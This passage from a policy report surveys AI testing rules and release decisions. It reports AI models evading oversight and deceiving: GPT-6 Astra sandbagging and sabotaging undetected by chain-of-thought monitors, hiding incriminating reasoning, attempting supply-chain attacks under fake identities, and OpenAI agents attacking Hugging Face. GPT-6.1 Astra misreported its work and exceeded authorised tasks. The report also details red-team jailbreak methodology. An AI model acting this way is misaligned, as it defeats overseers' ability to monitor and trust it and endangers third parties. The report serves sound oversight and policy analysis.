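No federal law in the United States requires developers to test general-purpose models before release. The federal government relies on voluntary access instead. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several departments to set up a scheme for "covered frontier models" within 60 days of 2 June. The order has two main parts:

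- A classified benchmarking process measures the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered".
- Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who will receive it early.

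The government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, but partners such as banks or power companies may receive the model weeks before the public does, so the government's period can end earlier than those reports suggest. A developer could also offer only two days, because 30 days is the maximum. An earlier proposal had set the review period at 90 days, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

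The classified benchmark is a capability evaluation, so it doesn't test the safeguards or the security of the weights. The order doesn't create a benchmark for biological weapons either. Agencies could examine these matters once they have access to a model, but the order doesn't require them to.

The order bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government therefore can't use that section to stop a release, even if the benchmark results are alarming. The article on Mondaq suggests that taking part may still become nearly mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. This is plausible for a company that hopes for government contracts, but less convincing for a developer whose model the NSA has never examined, because the public can't find out that the developer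 declined to take part.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Officials arranged to brief companies on 4 August. Until then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, according to people quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

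More than a month later, the framework's text was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or even disclose who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", but his comments don't reveal what the reviewers examined or found.

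A commentary in Semafor compares the secrecy unfavourably with the approval of medicines and car safety tests, which follow published rules. It also defends some of the secrecy, because early knowledge of what a model can do in cyberattacks may be valuable to the government. Another good reason to keep the benchmark questions secret is that developers could train on them. Neither reason applies to the number of days the reviewers had, the kinds of access they received or the names of the companies that took part, which the government could publish without giving attackers or developers any useful information about the benchmark. A company that never received a briefing also needs to know the terms before it can sensibly decide whether to join.

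Semafor also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only American developers' most advanced products and exempt cheaper software. If so, a foreign model, however capable, could enter the American market without even a voluntary review under the framework.

### Testing agreements and the September accord

The government was already testing models before the June order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave a centre in the Commerce Department access to major new models before and after public release. That centre later became CAISI, whose work on hijacked agents and ChatGPT Agent appears above, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreements are voluntary. They allow for joint research and feedback to the developer but give the centre no power over a release.

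The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had stopped making its research public, had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check whether the critics are right while the centre publishes nothing.

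In September 2026, the White House also obtained promises directly from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, which signed a non-binding accord on controlling their own models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates for parts of the accord at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. Companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

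By NIST's definition, an auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff is not testing. Whether the accord leads to any testing, and how good that testing is, depends on what each company asks its auditor to do.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, which it linked to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. The evaluators can receive source code, training data and unreleased versions of models,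 far more than most outside testers had in 2025. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments tests whether an outsider could steal the models' weights.

### California's SB 53

State laws on frontier models mainly require developers to disclose what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as "large" and have heavier duties.

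California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reviews mitigations before deployment, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights. The section doesn't mention adversarial testing or red teaming.

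A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

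The law requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it. If the framework promises two weeks of attacks on every new model, the state can penalise the developer up to $1 million per violation for skipping them. A developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

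This gives companies a reason to promise little, because they then have fewer promises to break. Publication partly offsets this incentive, since journalists, customers and competitors can compare frameworks. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

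Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasts this public reporting with the EU's rules, under which developers report to regulators. The EU's AI Office can receive details that a company would never publish, but outsiders can't check whether the Office reads them critically. Californians can read the summary, though it won't show which attacks the testers tried if the company left them out. SB 53 has one confidential channel, through which large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

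Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53's approach by arguing that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which practices to require. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and generates evidence for later rules, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They concede that California still has to strengthen those bodies, and they leave open how detailed the frameworks should be. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, and another now works for the office that receives California's reports. Their argument is a sound case for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for stopping there, because a state can't verify a test that the developer never ran.

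### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, it uses the same thresholds as SB 53 for computing power and revenue, and much the same language for frameworks and transparency reports. Wiley (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lists several differences:

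| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Test methods named | None | None |
| Published before or at release | Summaries of risk assessments and their results; extent of outside evaluation | Summaries of risk assessments; extent of outside evaluation |
| Regular confidential summaries on internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
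| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The new office in New York can also write regulations, including further reporting or publication requirements. It could require more detail about testing than either statute does now, such as the number of attacks or the access that outside testers received. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act, both of which are enforceable, requires an outside audit. The accord in Washington goes further on outside audits, but it is unenforceable.

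Illinois has taken a similar approach in SB 315. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 inspired the Illinois framework as well as New York's.

A state can also use its general laws against a developer. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state succeeds, developers will have a legal reason to contain their tests carefully even where no statute requires them to test.

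### The British code and the ETSI standard

Britain has no law that requires developers to test AI models before release, but its government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, which is the clearest of the general rules on security testing. The code applies to ordinary AI systems as well as the largest models, so the mail company could follow it.

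Principle 9 says that, as part of a security assessment, developers "shall" test every model, application and system they release to operators or users. Operators, the businesses that deploy a system, must also test it before deployment, with the developer's support. A company must meet the "shall" provisions to claim that it follows the code. The principle's "should" provisions are recommendations. For example, developers and operators should use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems, and developers should share their findings with operators.

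Under the principle, developers should also check that users can't work out non-public details of the model or its training data from its answers, and that the answers don't give users unintended influence over the system. Testers have to send hostile inputs to the model to check this, so part of the security testing is adversarial testing.

The mail company both builds and runs its assistant, so it would have the duties of a developer and an operator. A test under Principle 9 should find flaws like the leak between customers' stored answers. However, the code lets the company decide how thoroughly to test, and no regulator receives the results.

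ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the British code into an international specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard keeps the requirement to test before release. Like the code, it is voluntary, but a hospital or bank can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. Following the standard doesn't give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards give that presumption, and the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those for high-risk systems.

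### Pass marks in China

Unlike the Western rules above, China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, sets a score that a model must reach. It has applied since 1 November 2025 to companies that offer such services to the public in China. "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but many public services need to register with the internet regulator, and the application includes a security assessment. A company that ignores the standard may therefore find it hard to launch its service.

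The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and the standard mostly covers what a model writes. Its list of risks includes content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. Testing for most of these risks is not security testing as this report defines it, because a chatbot can criticise the government without anyone having compromised the system.

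The standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024. That document requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and sets these pass marks:

- In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
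- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is a sensible addition. Fixed thresholds also make it clear to everyone what counts as a pass, and make it harder for a company to change them after a disappointing result.

But the pass marks give less assurance than their precision suggests. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. If its true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, just below the mark, it will pass about one random sample in six by chance, so a company that quietly repeats the test will probably pass within a few tries. The overall rate also doesn't reflect how severe each failure is.

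A fixed bank of questions is closer to a benchmark than to adversarial testing, and a high score on it is little evidence that a system can resist adaptive attacks. The companies or outside firms that carry out the assessment send the results to the regulator, so the public doesn't see how hard the testers tried to make the system fail.

### Which rules require which activity

The mail company has no duties under Article 55, the June order or the state laws, because its model is too small. Article 15 won't apply to its ordinary assistant even after December 2027. Because the company plans to sell to people in Poland, its nearest legal duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 32 of that regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether security measures work. This supports the checks on mailbox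 keys and stored answers, but gives the company little reason to count how often the assistant helps a fraudster.

The requirements as of December 2026 are listed below, excluding data protection and the rules for medical devices, finance and defence described earlier. "Disclosure only" means the developer must publish its approach and follow it, but may choose whether and how to attack the model in testing.

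| Rule | Binding? | Security testing | Adversarial testing | Red-team exercise | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Protection required, no test named | Required | Not required | AI Office |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | No | Required, with some choice of method | Required for safeguards | Frequent attempts on network and buildings, or an equivalent measure | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
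| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Testing required, method left open | Resistance to hostile inputs required, method left open | Not required | Authorities; buyers get the main figures |
| US order of June 2026 | No | None | None named; classified test of cyber capability | None | Government, and developers as appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Public, in summary |
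| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Public, in summary |
| British code and EN 304 223 | No | Required before release | Recommended checks on model answers | Not required | Operators |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but important for registration | Not the main subject | Fixed questions with pass marks | Not required | Regulator |

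## From test results to a release decision

Of these rules, only China's standard sets a score at which a developer must hold a system back. In most cases the company itself must decide from its test results whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the system.

### From a finding to a signature

Suppose a tester reports that hidden text in an email made the mail assistant leave a message out of a summary. Someone first has to confirm the finding by repeating the attack on the version the company plans to release, since the fault may lie in the test copy or the judge model. Staff then rate the weakness for likelihood and harm, and either repair it or restrict the product to reduce the risk. Restriction is often faster, because an engineer can switch off a tool in a minute, while retraining a model may take weeks. After either change, the testers repeat the attack.

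High scores need confirming too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was concerned that the model's training data might have included the test material, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

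Some risk nearly always remains after the retest, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Testers can estimate the risk, but accepting it means exposing other people, such as the dentist's patients, to possible harm for the sake of a useful product. A senior manager should make that decision, preferably not the one responsible for sales. The European Commission's code applies a similar idea to the largest developers. They can satisfy its measure on responsibilities, for example, by having an executive who does not also run research or products monitor systemic risk.

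The record of a release decision should state who made it, what evidence they saw and what conditions would change it. Without this record, engineers and management can disagree after an incident about whether management had accepted the risk or thought the engineers had fixed the flaw.

### Three decision rules

| Rule | Main evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No unresolved severe flaw | Security testing, and routes found in red-team exercises | A company that tests less finds fewer flaws |
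| Failure rate below a set limit | Adversarial testing | Weak attacks produce a low rate |
| Safety case | All three activities, and capability evaluations | The argument may omit a danger or depend on guesses |

The rule against severe flaws is the easiest to apply, because each finding is either open or closed. It also makes the release decision depend on severity ratings, which puts pressure on the people who assign them. The mail company lowered the rating of its outdated attachment library from critical to high because the library ran in isolation. If only critical flaws blocked the launch, that one judgement would have decided whether it went ahead. The rule also misses flaws that are severe only in combination. Neither of the two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent seemed useful to an attacker until testers combined them with a prompt injection.

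A limit on the failure rate works for weaknesses that developers can reduce but not remove. The limit is less strict if the attacks used in testing are weak. It also needs a stated unit, since a 3% failure rate per attempt can mean that 30% of requests succeed at least once when each is tried repeatedly. The company should apply the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval, or a small sample could pass by chance. Choosing the limit is harder, because test results don't show how much risk is acceptable. A 1% chance of a clumsy fraudulent letter may be tolerable, but the same chance of a usable recipe for a weapon is not.

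A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a British defence standard and describes two kinds of case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues, mainly from capability evaluations, that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Once a model can do it, the developer needs a control case, which depends on safeguards. Adversarial tests and red-team exercises then have to show how well the safeguards hold, and security tests have to show that nobody can simply steal the model.

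The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the product, so they may argue towards release even if they are honest. A long document full of evidence can also hide the one assumption on which the argument depends. A reviewer should therefore ask which single claim, if false, would change the decision. Still, a safety case is the only one of the three rules that requires a company to explain why a result is good enough. The other two work best as minimum conditions that no argument can override.

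### From evasion time to added risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. AISI, which took part in the work, explains its purpose in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*: if developers can set thresholds on measured safeguard performance, outsiders can see why a company released a model or held it back.

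Suppose a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Without safeguards, the assistant in the example could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't make an inability case. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less risk than a threshold set in advance, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered to carry it out. Red-team members then try to get the model to answer as many as they can, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given time. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't ban testers but tells them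 when it would have. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

The conclusion depends on the testers trying hard to succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for success and replacing those who do much worse than the others. They would exclude anyone who holds shares in the developer, since that person gains if the attack fails. They would also let the testers use whatever a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

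To turn the testers' curves into a risk, the model needs seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How the time that novices invest in an attempt is distributed | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat experts |
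| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability evaluations |
| Q | Requests per unit of time that a novice makes to an unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

The added risk is the difference between the expected damage with the guarded assistant and the expected damage without any assistant:

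added risk = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt − a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The only unknown is p_post(t), the chance of success with the guarded assistant. The red team's result supplies it through this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice using an unguarded assistant would need time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) longer but give the same chance of success. In this model, safeguards work only by slowing novices down, so that some give up before they succeed.

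An invented example shows how much depends on E(r). Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, a success does $1 billion of damage, and attempts last 20 weeks on average. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant and 0.2 points with an unguarded assistant. A novice makes 10 requests a week, so each request takes half a working day.

Without the assistant, the average chance of success is 1% and the expected damage is $100 million a year. If getting past the safeguards adds one working day to each request, each request takes three times as long, so an attacker achieves in 20 weeks what would have taken 6.7 weeks with the unguarded model. The chance of success is then about 1.33% and the expected damage is $133 million a year.

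| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One working day for each request | $133 million | $33 million |
| Half a working day for each request | $200 million | $100 million |
| Two weeks once, then a jailbreak that always works | $360 million | $260 million |
| None | $400 million | $300 million |

If the threshold is $50 million, the developer may release the assistant in the first case but not in the second, although the only difference between them is half a day. In the third case, the safeguard takes two weeks to break, but it is not necessarily stronger than one that takes a day, because the novice spends the two weeks only once. A red team that stops at its first universal jailbreak and reports only the hours it took therefore leaves out much of the information the developer needs to make the decision.

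The other inputs matter as much as the red team's. If a successful attempt causes $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, the first case adds $330 million and fails. No tester can measure that figure, and experts may easily be wrong by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened. Clymer and colleagues admit that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Their view is reasonable as long as the developer reports how the result changes with the inputs.

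The model also makes six assumptions:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant.
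- They need a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing inputs that overstate the risk, such as the highest plausible number of useful requests per day. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is harder to defend. If somebody posts a working jailbreak, people who would never have tried may start, so the number of attempts, a, may rise just as E(r) falls.

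The safety argument also has to cover the period after release, because far more people then look for jailbreaks. The imaginary developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps the red team working afterwards, and corrects the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the risk is on course to cross the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, since novices still needed time to finish their attempts. They again assumed that the jailbreak would attract no new attempts.

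The method suits slow harms that need many requests. It works badly when an attacker needs only a few answers, can do the damage in days, or has so many routes to harm that no set of requests can represent them. Much cybercrime fits that description. The example also covers only novices using one route to harm, so it does not cover a state that stole the weights.

### Criteria, margins and reasons in the EU code

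The EU's voluntary code requires a similar argument from its signatories, with fewer numbers. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must describe and justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the risks that the code names.

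The developer must then add a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the testers may have failed to bring out its full ability, and attackers may bypass the safeguards. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can solve half of a set of weapons-related tasks, and its testers get a model to solve 46% in a hurried three weeks. With a serious margin, the developer would probably treat the model as having crossed the limit. The code does not specify how large the margin must be.

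Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to set out in writing a detailed justification with the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. The list of conditions is the most useful of these, because a developer that has written "this holds only while nobody has a universal jailbreak" will find it hard to argue, once somebody has one, that nothing has changed. If a listed condition comes true, the developer has to update the report.

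The AI Office can let a developer it considers to be acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the developer promptly sends an interim version with the reasons for the delay. The developer still chooses its own criteria and applies them itself. The code makes that judgement easier to criticise, but two companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models and both comply.

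### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for these decisions, and all three leave the decision inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Fortune (2026) describes the framework as an internal policy, but according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it required the company to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

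Under OpenAI's framework, a model that scores high on a capability test can still be released, but it needs safeguards, and the company's leadership judges whether they are sufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI discloses the change publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

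Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has long given the final say to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In earlier versions, Anthropic also promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company is therefore less bound by a failed test than it used to be.

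The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", a corporate governance body reviews its safety case before an external launch. This version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. As written, this is the clearest link between a test and a decision, but the governance body belongs to Google, and outsiders seldom see a case it has rejected.

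None of the three companies gives an outside evaluator a veto. Their promises have some legal force, since California can now penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But a court could more easily enforce "we will test for 20 days" than "we will release the model if safeguards are sufficient".

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations, for defensive security work. In the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, the company said it restricted access mainly because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It added that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

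These documented reasons show that a framework can set a minimum without fully describing how a company decides. The restriction was sensible because defenders could repair some flaws before criminals had an equally powerful tool. But a company that restricts a model voluntarily can lift the restriction without breaking any rule. A limited launch may also have suited Anthropic commercially, by attracting large customers and easing the demand for computing power. That is an inference, and the system card doesn't show how much such motives counted.

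### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra is easier to follow because the company published its reasoning in stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for caution: the early evidence about Astra, and the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models.

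A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. In tests led by experts, the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

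Two days later, the company released it. The reason OpenAI documented is that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence included these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task | 56% | 0% |
| Resisted prompt injections in third-party content | 96.23% | 99.79% |

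OpenAI also gave access in stages. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. Other users got a version with more restrictive safeguards, which the company expected to interrupt some legitimate work.

The decision resembles a safety case without the calculations. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a refusal rate below which OpenAI would have held the model back, so a reader can see that 91.5% is better than 59% but not why it is enough. The rate was measured on jailbreaks in OpenAI's own test set. Filters and account monitoring would stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but a skilled attacker would look for jailbreaks that aren't in the set.

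One premise was also weaker than for earlier models. OpenAI relies on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to catch unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI replies that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a fair answer about Astra's usual behaviour, but the monitors are a second layer of protection, meant to catch the exceptions.

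In AISI's simulations, the models carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked to, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

The two tests probably conflict because they put the models in different situations. OpenAI had designed its test after the Hugging Face attack, and its training had concentrated on respect for security restrictions. A model may learn to behave well in situations like those and still misbehave in others. This is an inference, but it would account for both results. The missing filters don't explain the conflict, because OpenAI's comparison of 56% with 0% also came from tests without production safeguards.

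OpenAI knew of the problem before AISI's September post. The security company Socket notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card had already described independent tests in which Astra attempted such attacks and created fake identities, but that the launch announcement left the tests out. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the announcement's seven-point safety overview does omit them. Whoever approved the release presumably knew of the result and thought the safeguards covered it, but the overview doesn't give that reasoning.

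Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The change log now warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning is correct, but it would have been more useful on the release date, 3 September. The capability tests give good support for the restrictions on cyber work. There was much weaker support for the claim that Astra was OpenAI's best-aligned model, because an independent test produced evidence against it.

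### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and reporting its work to the user.

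Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, which makes sense because a model trained to persist may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. A single score that averaged persistence and obedience could have shown no decline. OpenAI was right to treat the decline in obedience as a reason to stop, regardless of the model's other gains.

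Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI tested its own model internally, and no published rule set a passing score. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether it was held to the same standard that GPT-6 Astra had met.

Other pressures may have contributed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, although Mint notes that the agent was a different model. Jain's published explanation does not connect these events with the decision, so a link is plausible but unproven.

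### Commercial pressure and moving thresholds

The commercial circumstances, however, make the safety explanation more credible. OpenAI gave up the release on the day Anthropic launched a new model and just before its own developer conference, a moment that a company looking only at sales would hardly have chosen. The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and, according to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

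Delays like these don't show that commercial pressure is harmless, because they are only the cases in which developers chose caution. Outsiders can't count the cases in which a worrying result led to a new test, a gentler severity rating or a looser threshold. The most direct way to move a threshold is to rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the public would be no safer if one careful developer stopped while others went on. The argument has some force, especially for a company that would be stopping alone. But every developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them will stop, whatever their test results. Rewriting the promise openly was still better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it.

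Companies also change the tests. The Astra system card omits two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. OpenAI introduced harder conversations drawn from real use when its older safety tests had become too easy. These changes make the tests stricter and are easy to defend, but readers can no longer compare the new model's results with those of a model from two years ago.

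To separate good changes to its release criteria from convenient ones, a company can write down and date the criteria before the final tests and give a copy to someone outside the product team. It may still change a criterion after seeing the results, but it has to publish the old and new versions together, with its reason for the change and the result under each. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why this matters even when a company makes the cautious choice. Without published criteria, people have to take the company's word that its decision was justified, as they would if it had decided to release.

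### The decision on the mail assistant

The mail company wrote down three criteria before its last tests. The assistant may go on sale only if no flaw rated high or critical remains open. Hidden instructions must not make it omit an important email in more than 1% of the planned attempts in either language. If the red team obtains the letter, the company must close the route it used and let the team try again.

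The security testers find that anyone with a support login can read the stored answers of every customer. They rate this high. The developers limit each support employee's access to customers with an open request. The retest reveals no way around the limit, so the system meets the first criterion.

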